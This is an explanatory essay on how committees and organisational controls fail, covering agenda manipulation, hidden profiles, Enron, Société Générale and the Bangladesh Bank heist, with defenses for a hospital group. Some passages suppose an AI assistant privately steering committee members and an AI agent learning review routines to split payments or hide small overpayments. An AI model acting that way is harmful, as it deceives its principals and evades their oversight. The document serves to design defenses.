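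Committees often vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. Suppose majorities prefer supplier A to B, B to C, and C to A. If the committee votes on A and B first, A wins and then loses to C. Whichever supplier is left for the second vote wins in the same way, so whoever sets the order can choose the supplier.

Members can partly defend themselves by voting tactically. If the first vote is between A and B, member 1 can see that A would later lose to C, which member 1 likes least. By voting for B, member 1 gets B into the final, where it beats C. But the person setting the agenda can foresee this too. If everyone votes tactically, the winner is the option that beats the last one to enter, so an agenda setter who wants B to win puts C last.

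Cycles are fairly rare. If five members ranked three options at random, a cycle would leave them without a majority favorite about 7% of the time, and real colleagues usually agree more than random rankings would. But agenda control doesn't require a cycle. Suppose the hospital group's five committee members rank their current supplier and two possible replacements, North and South.

| Members | First choice | Second | Third |
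|---|---|---|---|
| Two members | North | Current | South |
| One member | South | Current | North |
| One member | Current | North | South |
| One member | Current | South | North |

In direct votes, the current supplier would beat North by three to two and South by four to one. But the agenda has the members vote on whether to switch before they choose a new supplier, an order most people would find logical. Three of them have a new supplier as their first choice, so they vote to switch. North then beats South by three to two. The hospitals end up with North although a majority prefers the current supplier, and the member who voted to switch in the hope of getting South gets their last choice.

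*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how Charles Plott and Michael Levine tried out agenda design on a real group. They belonged to a large flying club that had to choose a fleet of aircraft. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members disagreed strongly about the rest. The club planned to meet once and decide by majority vote. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda, so they designed a series of questions that narrowed the options step by step, and the club chose the kind of fleet the two of them wanted.

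One meeting can't show that the agenda caused the result, since the club might have chosen that fleet anyway. So Plott and Levine also ran laboratory votes in which they set the participants' preferences by paying them different amounts for different outcomes. They concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can apparently control a group's decision within some range of circumstances, but they did not know how wide that range was.

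Later work suggests that agenda setters have more power than theorists first thought. Many had argued that an agenda setter has almost dictatorial power over people who vote sincerely but much less over people who vote tactically. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Peter Ordeshook and Thomas Schwartz pointed out that this argument covered only agendas in which each vote sets one option against another. Legislatures and committees also use other types. Once these are included, agendas have more influence, even over tactical voters.

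To use this power, the agenda setter has to know roughly how the members will vote. A human secretary mostly has to guess, but an AI agent that handles the members' email and answers their questions about the bids may have a much better idea. It can also test more agendas than a person could. Ten options can enter a series of pairwise votes in about 1.8 million orders, which a computer can test in seconds.

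### Hidden profiles

A committee can also miss the best option because each member knows a different part of the case for it. Psychologists call this a hidden profile. Suppose all five members know the same three points for bidder A, and each also knows one point for bidder B that the others don't. If all the points matter equally, every member sees A ahead by three to one. Together they have five points for B and three for A, but they will only find this out if they share what they know.

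Ordinary discussion is biased towards what everyone already knows. If each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any point they know, a point that all five know will come up 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), but a point only one member knows will come up 30% of the time. On average, the committee will hear 2.5 of the points for A and 1.5 of the points for B.

Garold Stasser and William Titus demonstrated the problem in 1985 by asking groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student president. When every student had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate. When the researchers divided the same information so that each student saw only some of the best candidate's strengths, 18% did.

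In 2012, Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this kind, covering 3,189 groups. Groups mentioned far more shared information than unique information, a difference of two standard deviations. Groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups in which everyone had all the facts. Groups did better when members mentioned more of the unique information. Many of these experiments used strangers and invented problems, so the gap may be smaller among colleagues who know one another's expertise.

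AI agents have the same weakness. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) tested 15 models on 65 hidden-profile tasks. Single agents with all the information answered 80.7% of the tasks correctly, compared with 30.1% for groups that had to pool the same information. The researchers also gave three of the tasks to groups of people. Their accuracy rose from 12.5% before discussion to 38.5% afterwards, still below the 60.4% achieved by people who had all the facts from the start.

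Adding agents or extending the discussion didn't reliably help. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three but by less than one point in groups of seven, though the researchers tested the larger groups on only five tasks each. GPT-4.1 agents did better after 15 rounds of discussion than after five or 20. Telling them to share everything they knew raised their accuracy from 23% to 47%.

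The agents had more trouble sharing the facts than reasoning about them. On a set of 18 tasks, GPT-4.1 groups normally got 4% right, but they got 93% right when each agent had to disclose everything in the first round. A lighter procedure raised their accuracy to 80%, and that of two Gemini models to more than 70%. In each of two rounds, every agent shared one or two relevant facts and one reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summed up the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. These are 2025 models, so newer ones may need less help, but the procedure takes little enough effort to use anyway.

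*Consilience* (2026), another paper on groups of AI agents, adds that a group must judge when its consensus has enough support to end the discussion. In a hidden profile, early agreement is a poor sign that the group is right, because everyone starts with mostly the same misleading evidence.

Whoever distributes a committee's papers can deliberately create a hidden profile. A secretary, human or AI, might send every member the case for A but send each point for B to only one member, perhaps on the reasonable grounds that it concerns that member's department. Every fact would reach the committee, so an auditor who checked the file would find nothing missing.

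### Persuading one member to win the rest

A sponsor who needs several people's consent may have to convince only one of them. *Consensus Building* (Caillaud and Tirole, 2007) models a sponsor who chooses which committee members receive a detailed report on a project. The report is genuine, but reading it takes effort. A member who hasn't read it can still learn something from knowing that a colleague read it and approved the project.

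Suppose a surgeon and a finance manager must both approve a project. Each will gain 10 if it suits them and lose 10 if it doesn't. Either can read the report to find out, but loses 1 by doing so. Initially, the project has a 60% chance of suiting the surgeon and a 40% chance of suiting the manager. Any project that suits the manager also suits the surgeon.

The manager would not approve the project without reading the report, because approving it would lose 2 on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10). If the sponsor gives the manager the report, the project passes 40% of the time. The sponsor does better by giving the report only to the surgeon, who reads it and approves 60% of the time. The manager then works out that the surgeon's approval raises the chance of gaining to 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%, and approves without reading anything, so the project passes 60% of the time.

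The manager acted sensibly, because approving gives an average gain of 2 and refusing gives nothing. But the manager would have gained 3.4 on average by also reading the report whenever the surgeon approved. Caillaud and Tirole call the sponsor's strategy a persuasion cascade, and it works because the sponsor controls who gets the report.

The best person for the sponsor to approach first is someone doubtful enough to read the report, with interests close enough to the manager's for their approval to be informative. That may not be the project's biggest supporter. If the surgeon had a 95% chance of gaining, they would approve without reading the report, and the manager would learn nothing from the approval. If the two members' interests were unrelated, the surgeon's approval would not change the manager's mind either. A committee with varied interests is therefore harder to win over this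 way.

Adding another veto can also make a project easier to pass. Suppose the manager has only an 8% chance of gaining. Deciding alone, the manager would reject the project without reading the report, since the expected gain of 0.8 is less than the reading cost of 1. But if a surgeon with a 15% chance of gaining reads the report and approves, the manager's chance rises to 53%. The manager then approves too, so the project passes 15% of the time.

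### When one AI assistant advises every member

Caillaud and Tirole's model, which was not about AI, helps explain the risk when all the members of a committee privately consult the same assistant. Members reveal their doubts through the questions they ask, so the assistant could work out whom to convince first. It could also give each member different reasons, which a human lobbyist would find hard to do consistently across separate conversations.

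The sponsor in the model cannot invent an endorsement, but an AI assistant could tell every member that the others were already comfortable with a proposal. It might not have to lie. The working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), shows that a sponsor can sometimes benefit from leaving each member unsure whether the others support the proposal. In the simpler strategies, the sponsor wants members to know who has approved, so they gain nothing by talking among themselves. When the sponsor relies on uncertainty, conversations between members could make the strategy fail.

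Even an honest assistant can make a committee less accurate if every member follows it. If five members each have a 70% chance of judging correctly and their errors are independent, a majority will be right about 84% of the time. If they all follow one assistant that is right 70% of the time, the committee's accuracy falls to 70%, the same as a single member's.

Committees can reduce these risks without banning the assistant. They can bar it from describing other members' opinions and give every member access to all its advice on the decision. They can also ask it the most important questions in the meeting, so that everyone sees the same answer. Members may ask fewer frank questions if colleagues can read them, so the shared record might show only the assistant's answers and the facts it relied on.

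### What Enron's directors could have asked

The American energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, after years of using outside partnerships to make its finances look better. Its board had approved many of these arrangements. *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), a report by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes 15 experienced directors, several of them experts in finance or accounting, who nearly always voted unanimously. Those interviewed could recall only two occasions in many years when anyone had dissented.

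Enron's managers had a lot of influence over what its directors discussed. Committee chairmen typically worked out their agendas with management by telephone, the board did not routinely meet without management, and the directors rarely talked to one another between meetings. In June 1999, management asked the board to let the chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run LJM1, a private partnership that would do business with Enron. Management had faxed the proposal to the directors three days earlier, and the finance committee had not reviewed it. The board approved it during a one-hour telephone meeting that also dealt with a stock split, a new corporate jet and a power plant in the Middle East.

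Some of what followed resembles selective persuasion. In May 2000, management asked the finance committee to approve the first of the "Raptors", complex deals that later helped Enron hide almost $1 billion of investment losses in a year. Before the meeting, managers briefed individual directors at length, including the committee's chairman, Herbert Winokur. Early briefings are common and often useful, and the subcommittee's account doesn't show that these changed any votes. But some directors had heard a long private case for a deal that managers presented to the committee in five pages.

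Those five pages listed "accounting scrutiny" as a risk, and the corporate secretary wrote in a note at the meeting, "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L volatility". This meant that Enron would still bear the losses, but its reported profits would look steadier. A director could have asked who would pay if the investments and Enron's own shares fell together, as they later did.

Other questions would also have been simple to ask.

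| What directors saw or heard | What they could have asked | What they would have learned |
|---|---|---|
| A single page listing eight partnership deals, each in ten words or fewer | May we see the approval sheets? | Some deals had no sheet, and some sheets lacked required signatures |
| A projected return of about 18% for the second partnership | What are the partnerships telling their own investors? | By October 2000, they were claiming 69% |
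| Fastow spent three hours a week on partnerships that had brought Enron $2 billion in cash | How much has Fastow earned? | By October 2001, $45 million |
| Fastow had sold his stake | Who bought it? | One of his former senior staff |

One director, Charles LeMaistre, did try to find out how much outside income Fastow had. After the finance committee requested a review in October 2000, he twice asked Enron's senior compensation officer for information on all top officers' outside income, without naming Fastow, to avoid gossip. She said she did not have the information, and he let the matter drop. A year later, after a newspaper article had prompted the board to telephone Fastow, LeMaistre learned the amount and wrote "incredible" in the margin of his notes.

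A special committee of the board, led by William Powers, reported in February 2002 that management was primarily responsible for the abuses but that a more vigilant board could have prevented them or caught them earlier. Winokur also sat on that committee, so it was not fully independent of the people it judged. The subcommittee went further and found that the board had known about much of what was wrong. All 13 directors it interviewed rejected the criticism and said they had reasonably relied on management, the auditor Andersen and the company's lawyers.

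Both accounts seem partly right. Managers did mislead the board about some facts, such as which employees profited from the partnerships. But in February 1999 Andersen had told the audit committee that some of Enron's accounting practices pushed the limits of what was acceptable, and no director asked for a second opinion. Hindsight makes such warnings look clearer than they were, though asking for the approval sheets would have taken only a minute. The board had several apparent safeguards, but the directors assumed other people were operating them. For instance, they thought the company's president was reviewing the partnership deals, but he later testified that nobody had required him to.

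### Staged agreement at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message about a secret transaction that appeared to come from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected fraud, but set their doubts aside after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Over the following days, the employee made 15 transfers totaling about HK$200 million, or roughly $25 million. They discovered the fraud when they checked with head office.

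The Hong Kong police said everyone else on the call was fake. The criminals had apparently prepared the footage in advance from public video and audio, and the employee had little real conversation with anyone. Arup confirmed in May 2024 that it was the company involved and said nobody had broken into its internal systems.

One familiar face on the call might not have convinced an employee who was already suspicious, but several colleagues going along with the request made it look as if the company had already agreed to it. Their agreement was not evidence that the request was genuine, and neither was that of the fake chief executive and lawyer in the alleged $129 million fraud.

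Members of a real committee can make the same mistake. A member who joins late and finds four colleagues in agreement should ask whether they reached that view separately. If they all heard it from the same assistant or sponsor, their agreement should count as about one opinion. For a payment request, the simplest check is still to call the requester back on a known number.

### Comparing the defenses

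Five procedures address these problems. The costs are rough estimates for a five-person committee.

| Defense | Mainly protects against | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written individual views before discussion | Hidden profiles | 30 minutes per member | Strong for AI groups, fair for people |
| Separate sources for separate members | One false source, private persuasion | Several hours per member | Mostly indirect |
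| Options added by someone other than the proposer | Agenda control | A day or more per serious option | Voting theory and individual cases |
| A record of who set the agenda | Agenda control | Ten minutes per meeting | Indirect |
| Secret first vote | Pressure to agree | Ten minutes per meeting | Fair, mostly from laboratories |

**Written views** should contain facts as well as opinions. In experiments published in 2010, Andreas Mojzisch and Stefan Schulz-Hardt found that people who learned their colleagues' preferences before a discussion paid less attention to the information in it and made worse decisions. Writing "North delivered late to our clinic twice in March" therefore helps the other members more than writing "I prefer North", which may do some harm. In the procedure that Li and colleagues tested, members also give a reason to doubt the leading option, so even its supporters have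 to look for problems.

**Separate sources** for each member make a single false document less dangerous, but they also create hidden profiles, because each member knows things the others don't. A committee that divides its sources without having members write down what they found may do worse than one that reads the same file together.

**Options from someone else** would have helped in the example with North and South if the proposer had left out the current supplier altogether. But a longer list makes cycles more likely. If five members rank the options at random, the chance that no option beats every other by majority vote rises from about 7% with three options to 20% with five. The committee can handle this by asking members to rank all the options and then comparing every pair. With four options, one set of ballots decides all six comparisons.

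**An agenda record** can expose a pattern of manipulated votes, though it won't prevent the manipulation. It should show who proposed each option, who removed any, and who chose the order and the wording of the questions. Suppose the secretary's favorite of three options came last in the voting order in nine of the past twelve votes. If the order were random, that option would come last at least that often only about 0.4% of the time. Enron's minutes recorded what the board approved, but an assessor would also want to know who had put the items on the agenda and why the finance committee had not seen LJM1 first.

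**A secret first vote** lets members disagree before they know which side is winning. In Solomon Asch's experiments in the 1950s, people judged the lengths of lines after hearing others give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group much less often when they could write their answers privately. But secrecy makes it harder to hold members responsible for their votes, so the final vote should usually be open. Whoever sets the agenda should not see the first ballots until the order of the votes is fixed.

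Some committees appoint a devil's advocate, who must argue against the leading option. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed freely, but also had more personal conflict, which might make a decision harder to carry out. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger. Results for AI agents vary even more. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding one adversarial agent to a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 89% to 31%. Asking every member for one objection seems safer than assigning one person or agent to oppose everything.

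### A procedure for the hospital group's committee

The supply contract is large enough to justify all five defenses. Two weeks before the meeting, the chair publishes the options and the voting method and records who proposed each option. The head of surgical services wants to switch suppliers, so someone else, such as the warehouse manager, adds at least one alternative. The alternative could be to keep the current supplier with penalties for late delivery, or to split the contract between two companies. The AI agent may help describe the options, but it doesn't choose their order or write the ballot.

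The committee already plans for its members to collect different evidence, including calls to customers. Two days before the meeting, each member writes down up to three facts that the others may not know, where each fact came from, and one reason the leading bid could be the wrong choice. A human clerk sends all five notes to everyone without summarizing them. At half a page each, they take about five minutes to read.

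The meeting starts with questions about those facts. Members then rank the options on paper, and the clerk counts how many members prefer each option in every pair and reads out the results. If the members ranked their choices as in the earlier example, the clerk would report that the current supplier beats both rivals. The members would know this before anyone asked them to vote on "switching". They can then discuss why they disagree and rank the options again, this time openly.

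Writing the notes takes the five members about two and a half hours in total, and the two rounds of voting add perhaps 20 minutes to the meeting. Preparing the extra option takes about a day. This is a reasonable amount of work for a $2.4 million contract but far too much for a routine order of gloves.

The committee also needs a rule for cycles, where no option beats all the others in the open vote. It could extend the current contract for three months and look for better evidence. That rule would benefit the current supplier, and anyone who wanted to block a change could exploit it by adding options until a cycle appeared. The chair should therefore accept no new options once the list is published, and the committee should have to choose after one extension.

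## Finding weak points in routines, exceptions and deadlines

The hospital group's committee can spend hours on one supply contract, but most purchases never reach a committee. The group's AI agent places 6,000 small reorders a year. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 500 hours, so the group relies on a routine.

A routine saves attention because people decide in advance what to check and what to ignore. Anyone who learns the routine also learns what nobody checks, and can hide a false payment or report there.

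| Routine | Example at the hospital group | What could go unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Review threshold | Managers review only payments of $10,000 or more | Many smaller payments to one supplier |
| Automatic renewal | A software contract renews unless somebody cancels 90 days ahead | A year of poor service, if the performance report arrives after the deadline |
| Standard explanation | Clerks put mismatched invoices down to late paperwork | A false invoice that causes the same mismatch |
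| Handover | A manager leaves ten weeks before the replacement starts | Anything that only the old manager checked |
| Holiday | One clerk covers for three in late December | A request that nobody is available to confirm |
| Urgent exception | A ward can skip the second signature in an emergency | Requests that somebody has wrongly labeled urgent |

An assessor can find the thresholds and renewal dates in written procedures, but has to ask staff what they usually skip to find the standard explanations and habitual exceptions.

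### Payments just under the threshold

Suppose a fake supplier sends the hospital group 30 invoices for $9,500 each. The group pays $285,000 without a manager looking at any of it, even though everyone has followed the rule that managers review payments of $10,000 or more.

A cumulative limit adds the payments together. If managers must also review any payment that takes a supplier's unreviewed total for the year above $25,000, the first two invoices, totaling $19,000, go through and the third triggers a review. The group should also total payments by bank account and by the person or AI agent who entered them. Otherwise, 15 false suppliers could each collect two payments and the group would still lose $285,000.

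Under random review, managers instead check a random share of small payments before the money goes out. The chance of finding at least one false payment follows the same formula as for random checks of summaries. The table shows the results for the 30 invoices, assuming that managers recognize any false invoice they check and then stop the rest.

| Small payments reviewed | Chance of catching the fraud | Average loss |
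|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $285,000 |
| 2% | 45% | $212,000 |
| 5% | 79% | $142,000 |
| 10% | 96% | $82,000 |

If managers recognize only half of the false invoices they check, reviewing 5% of payments gives a 53% chance of catching the fraud.

The cumulative limit does much better in this example, but random review catches fraud more easily when the money is split into more invoices. If the false supplier sent 300 invoices for $950 each instead, a 5% review would stop the fraud after an average loss of about $18,000. A threshold rewards splitting, so random review works well alongside it.

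An assessor can also look for splitting in past records. If the group made 140 payments between $9,000 and $9,999 last year but only 20 between $10,000 and $10,999, people are probably keeping amounts below the threshold. They may just want to avoid a week's wait for approval, but the threshold is no longer selecting the payments that most need review.

### The alerts about Jérôme Kerviel

In January 2008 the French bank Société Générale announced a loss of €4.9 billion on trades by one employee, Jérôme Kerviel. His job should have carried little risk, because each position was meant to offset another. But he made enormous bets on share prices without offsetting them, and entered fictitious trades that made them look balanced.

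The most detailed account is *Mission Green* (2008), Société Générale's internal inspection report, though the bank had an interest in appearing deceived rather than complicit. According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted that his superiors knew about his excesses, which they denied. The inspectors found that his managers had tolerated some unauthorized trading within the day but did not know the size of his hidden positions. A French court convicted Kerviel in 2010.

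The finance minister's *Rapport au Premier ministre* (2008) points out that Kerviel knew the control procedures well because he had worked in the middle office, the unit that checks trades. Many checks took place on predictable dates, so he cancelled fictitious trades before anyone was due to confirm them, then entered new ones. He also varied the types of trade so he seldom had to explain himself to the same person twice. The inspectors counted 947 fictitious trades that hid his open positions and 115 that hid profits he had already made.

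Kerviel also benefited when his direct manager left in January 2007 and the bank had no replacement in place until April. He started building his largest positions during this gap, and they had reached €5.5 billion by late March. That month he approved the results of his own main portfolio.

Société Générale's inspectors found that the bank's controls had raised 74 alerts about his trading between June 2006 and January 2008. The inspectors linked 39 directly to the fraud and 25 indirectly, and found no link for the other ten.

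| Check | Alerts | Why the alerts did not expose the fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Market-risk limits | 25 | Staff blamed recurring problems in recording trades and made sure the figures returned to normal |
| Trading results against accounts | 13 | Staff accepted Kerviel's explanations, even unlikely ones, and managers did not react |
| Unmatched or incomplete trades | 10 | The procedure did not tell staff to verify his answers |
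| Account balances | 7 | Staff only had to confirm that internal data explained the balances |
| Details of new trades | 6 | The procedure did not tell staff to verify his answers |
| Trades with other companies in the group | 5 | Staff accepted that someone had entered the wrong counterparty |
| Settlement and clearing | 4 | Staff accepted corrections without proof |
| Exposure to one counterparty | 2 | One unit passed the alerts on, and another did not try to understand his answers |
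| Brokers' fees | 1 | Staff only had to match the fees to invoices |
| Capital requirements | 1 | This alert led to the discovery |

Most of these employees followed their procedures, which required them to clear discrepancies, and cancelling a fictitious trade cleared the discrepancy it had caused. The French banking regulator, the Commission bancaire (2008), reached a similar conclusion when it reprimanded the bank and fined it €4 million. It also found that the bank had no system for noticing when many anomalies came from the same trader.

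Such a system could have helped. By the end of May 2007, more than seven months before the discovery, six kinds of check had produced 17 of the alerts that inspectors later linked directly to the fraud. Without the same count for other traders, we can't say how unusual 17 was. But a manager who saw all 17 together would have had good reason to ask for evidence from outside the bank.

In early January 2008, near the end of the fraud, risk staff noticed eight trades that created a huge exposure to one broker. An employee asked Kerviel about them but did not understand his answer, as the employee later admitted. When Kerviel cancelled the trades, the alert disappeared from the daily report and the risk staff considered the problem solved.

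However, the accounting department had received a copy of the data the day before Kerviel cancelled the eight trades. When it used that copy to calculate how much capital the bank needed, the trades reappeared. Kerviel then named a different bank as the counterparty and produced a forged message as evidence. On Saturday, January 19, after 18 months of alerts, his superiors checked with that bank, which Kerviel did not control, and learned that the trades were fictitious.

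### A long weekend at Bangladesh Bank

In February 2016, thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh Bank, the country's central bank, and sent false payment orders to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the part of the US central bank that held Bangladesh Bank's account. Reuters journalists Das and Spicer found that the thieves asked for $951 million in 35 orders and that the New York Fed paid five of them, worth $101 million.

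The thieves appear to have chosen their timing carefully. The weekend in Bangladesh is Friday and Saturday, while New York's is Saturday and Sunday, so the two banks shared no working day between Thursday and Monday. Dhaka was also 11 hours ahead of New York.

| Dhaka | New York | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday evening | Thursday, 9:55 a.m. | The first false order reaches the Fed after most staff in Dhaka have gone home |
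| Friday, about 4 a.m. | Thursday, about 5 p.m. | Fed staff send a query about 12 orders |
| Friday, 10:30 a.m. | Thursday, 11:30 p.m. | The official on duty in Dhaka finds no printed confirmations |
| Saturday, 12:30 p.m. | Saturday, 1:30 a.m. | Staff in Dhaka print the messages and discover the theft |
| Monday, about noon | Monday, about 1 a.m. | Bangladesh Bank gets an urgent message through its payment system |
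| Tuesday morning | Monday evening | The Fed reports that it has alerted the other banks involved |

A printer at Bangladesh Bank routinely produced a paper record of each payment message, which could have exposed the theft on Friday morning, but the thieves had disabled the printer. The official on duty assumed that it had broken down, as it had before, and asked colleagues to fix it. They left for the day without doing so. As at Société Générale, staff accepted a familiar explanation and didn't investigate further.

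When staff saw the messages, almost 40 hours after the first false order, they could not reach anyone in New York. They emailed an address from the Fed's website and tried its telephone and fax numbers, but Fed staff monitored these only on weekdays. The Fed has since set up a 24-hour hotline.

The Fed's routines did little to check whether an order was normal for that customer. Over the previous eight months, Bangladesh Bank had sent fewer than two orders per working day and none to an individual. Then 35 arrived within about four hours, most of them to individuals. Fed staff rejected all 35 at first because they lacked some routing details. The thieves added the details and resent the orders, and five went through automatically. Computers approved most of the roughly 2,000 transfer requests the Fed handled each day, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Before massive Bangladesh heist, New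 York Fed feared such cyber attacks*. A Fed official said the scanners were effective against money laundering and sanctions violations but would not stop fraudulent transfers.

Yet the sanctions check saved most of the money. Many of the orders named a Philippine bank whose address included the word "Jupiter", and the US sanctions list included a shipping company and a tanker named Jupiter. The match was a coincidence, but it made Fed staff look more closely. Dark Reading's *Bangladesh Bank Heist Fed First Blocked Then Allowed Transfers* (2016) reports that the Fed held 30 orders for a sanctions review. Those orders were worth about $850 million.

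The check had missed the same word in four orders that the Fed had already paid. Those orders sent $81 million to the Philippines, and most of it disappeared. A fifth, for $20 million, went to Sri Lanka and came back because of a spelling mistake. A person familiar with the Fed's response called the outcome a "total fluke", so it is weak evidence that sanctions checks protect against fraud. It is better evidence for stopping a payment and reviewing all of it, whatever first prompted the stop.

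### When exceptions become the standard

A standard can also weaken without anyone trying to exploit it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber rings had failed to seal a joint in a booster rocket, and hot gas escaped through it.

Gas was not supposed to damage these rings at all, but engineers found some damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, concluded that the rings had a sufficient safety margin, and recommended flying again. Later damage seemed less alarming because they had already explained the earlier damage and the shuttle had returned safely. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people gradually accept what their original standard would have ruled out. In her account, the engineers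 mostly followed the rules and believed they were acting safely.

The official inquiry, led by William Rogers, found the same pattern in NASA's paperwork. After severe damage on a flight in 1985, NASA formally listed the problem as a reason not to launch. A manager then waived the restriction for each of the six flights before *Challenger*'s last.

The evening before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, warned that the cold could stop the rings from sealing. The discussion focused on flights with ring damage, and these had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The inquiry later included the undamaged flights and found that the rings had suffered damage on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, but on all four at 63°F or below. *Challenger* launched at about 36°F. A list of exceptions can mislead readers who don't compare it with the ordinary cases.

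Charles Perrow, another sociologist, argued in the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents* that Vaughan's account substitutes culture for power. Thiokol's engineers opposed launching in such cold weather, which they had not come to regard as normal. NASA managers challenged them, and Thiokol's own managers overruled them. If Perrow is right, better records of past exceptions would not have saved the crew, because the people with the power to stop the launch had already heard the warning.

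Vaughan's account seems to explain the years of gradual acceptance better, and Perrow's the final evening. An assessor should therefore find out how often exceptions occur, who pressed for them, and whether anyone who objected could have stopped them.

A similar drift occurred at Société Générale. The Commission bancaire found that traders on Kerviel's desk often exceeded their risk limits. The rules required firm limits, but people at the bank treated these as warnings because they thought they were fairly low. A breach by Kerviel therefore attracted less attention than it would have on a desk where breaches were rare.

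### What a capable AI agent would change

These records all concern people, so any lesson about AI agents is an inference. The most likely difference is how quickly an agent could learn a routine. Kerviel learned the bank's controls by working in the department that ran them. An agent with access to a year of payment records could probably work out which payments managers review and how long they take. It might exploit a routine without having a hidden aim. If its instructions reward fast delivery, it could discover that orders below $10,000 arrive sooner and split larger orders to stay below that amount.

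An agent that learned from past approvals might also treat tolerated exceptions as the rule. If clerks have skipped the second signature on half of all "urgent" orders, the agent would learn from the records that this is normal, whatever the written policy requires.

AI agents and human attackers differ less in patience. According to an FBI affidavit published by the US Department of Justice, the Bangladesh Bank thieves first got into the bank's network about a year before the theft. But keeping up a deception is hard work for a person. The inspectors at Société Générale thought managing the fictitious trades was probably a lot of work for Kerviel, and he resisted taking vacations, even though his manager raised the issue four times. An agent could maintain thousands of false entries and would never need a vacation. To get the benefit of a compulsory vacation, an organization would have to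 periodically hand the agent's work to a person or a different system.

An agent could also spread a distortion across many small transactions. If the hospital group's agent overpaid by $5 on each of its 6,000 reorders, the group would lose $30,000 a year, or 2% of what it spends on them. No reasonable threshold would flag any one of these overpayments. A random review of 5% would cover 300 orders, but reviewers would notice the problem only if they compared the prices with the contract.

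But an agent can do only what its permissions allow. Kerviel could create, change and delete trades himself because the bank had not yet extended a planned ban on this to his desk. An agent that can propose an order but can't approve it, change a supplier's details or delete a record has far fewer ways to hide what it does. It may also be unable to carry a plan from one month to the next unless the organization gives it a lasting memory.

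An agent may also leave better evidence than a person. The software that connects it to email and payment systems can record every action, and a distortion repeated thousands of times gives investigators many examples to analyze. Even people who try to hide what they did often leave evidence. Inspectors reconstructed most of Kerviel's cancelled trades, and the thieves at Bangladesh Bank deleted some traces of their login attempts but left others. However, records only work as a defense if the agent cannot alter them and somebody else reads them.

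### What the defenses cost in delay

People tend to drop checks that slow them down or seem redundant. Société Générale stopped a daily check on one kind of accounting entry in 2006, after automating the monthly check, and Kerviel later used such entries to hide profits within the month. Six months after the Bangladesh theft, the two central banks agreed to withdraw some of the extra payment checks they had added in response, according to Reuters' *NY Fed and Bangladesh’s Central Bank Are Scaling Back Cybersecurity Measures* (2016). It therefore makes sense to choose defenses that people will still tolerate after a year without incidents.

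The delays in this table are rough estimates for the hospital group.

| Defense | Works best against | Delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative limits | Split payments | About a day for payments that exceed a limit | Payments that nobody has grouped together |
| Random checks | Distortions repeated many times | About a day for one small payment in 20 | A single false payment |
| Exception log read outside the unit | Shortcuts that have become normal | None for the transaction, but up to a month before anyone sees a pattern | Exceptions that nobody records |
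| Cooling-off period | False urgency | One or two working days for each action covered | Real emergencies |
| Outside evidence before closing an alert | False explanations | From an hour to two days for each alert | Too many alerts |

**Cumulative limits** delay the fewest payments, so the hospital group could introduce them first. It should base them on past spending, because if ordinary suppliers exceed a limit every week, staff will soon ignore those warnings too.

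**Random checks** take more work. If the group makes 20,000 small payments a year, checking 5% of them at 15 minutes each takes 250 hours. As with summaries, someone other than the agent should choose the sample, after the agent has entered the payments.

An **exception log** should record who asked for each exception, who approved it, which step they skipped, and when the permission ends. Someone from another department should review the log, because people in the same unit may already regard the shortcut as normal. The reviewer also needs the number of ordinary transactions, since ten exceptions among 20 orders from one ward are more worrying than ten among 2,000. If the same exception occurs three times, the organization could require a manager to change the rule or enforce it.

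A **cooling-off period** is worth the delay only for actions that are hard to undo, such as the first payment to a new bank account or a letter ending a supply contract. It should end when the right person confirms the action, not when a set time passes without an objection. A 24-hour wait that began on that Thursday evening in Dhaka would have ended on Friday evening, before anybody at Bangladesh Bank knew about the orders. Hospitals can't always wait, so urgent medical purchases need a separate route with a spending cap and an outside review on the next working day.

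**Outside evidence** would probably have done the most to stop Kerviel. The 74 alerts about him came to about one a week, and one call to a supposed counterparty could have exposed many of the false trades. Staff had other traders to check too, so the bank could have required calls only for large amounts or repeated alerts. At the hospital group, a clerk with a mismatched invoice could ask the warehouse what arrived before accepting the supplier's explanation. At 15 minutes each, checking 20 mismatches a week would take five hours.

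An organization can sometimes reduce its exposure without delaying anything. The hospital group reviews its automatic reorders once a quarter, by which time the agent may have spent $375,000. If the group reviewed a sample every week instead, the amount at stake between reviews would fall to about $29,000, and every order could still go out on time.

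## Handling comments, applications and submissions written in bulk

The hospital group can choose which suppliers to invite, but a regulator that consults the public has to accept whatever arrives. Legislators' offices, grant panels and scientific conferences are in much the same position. They invite material from strangers because someone nobody thought to ask may have the most useful information, but this openness also makes them easy to flood.

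### Two effects of volume

US federal agencies must take public comments into account when they write regulations, according to Axios' *Investigation shows paid campaign flooded FCC with fake comments* (2021). In environmental reviews, staff do more than count letters. PNNL, a US government research laboratory, describes a process in which staff divide each letter into passages that express one idea, sort them by subject, and pass them to an expert. Legislators' offices have fewer resources. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes a handful of staff who can't keep up with messages by email, telephone, fax, post and social media.

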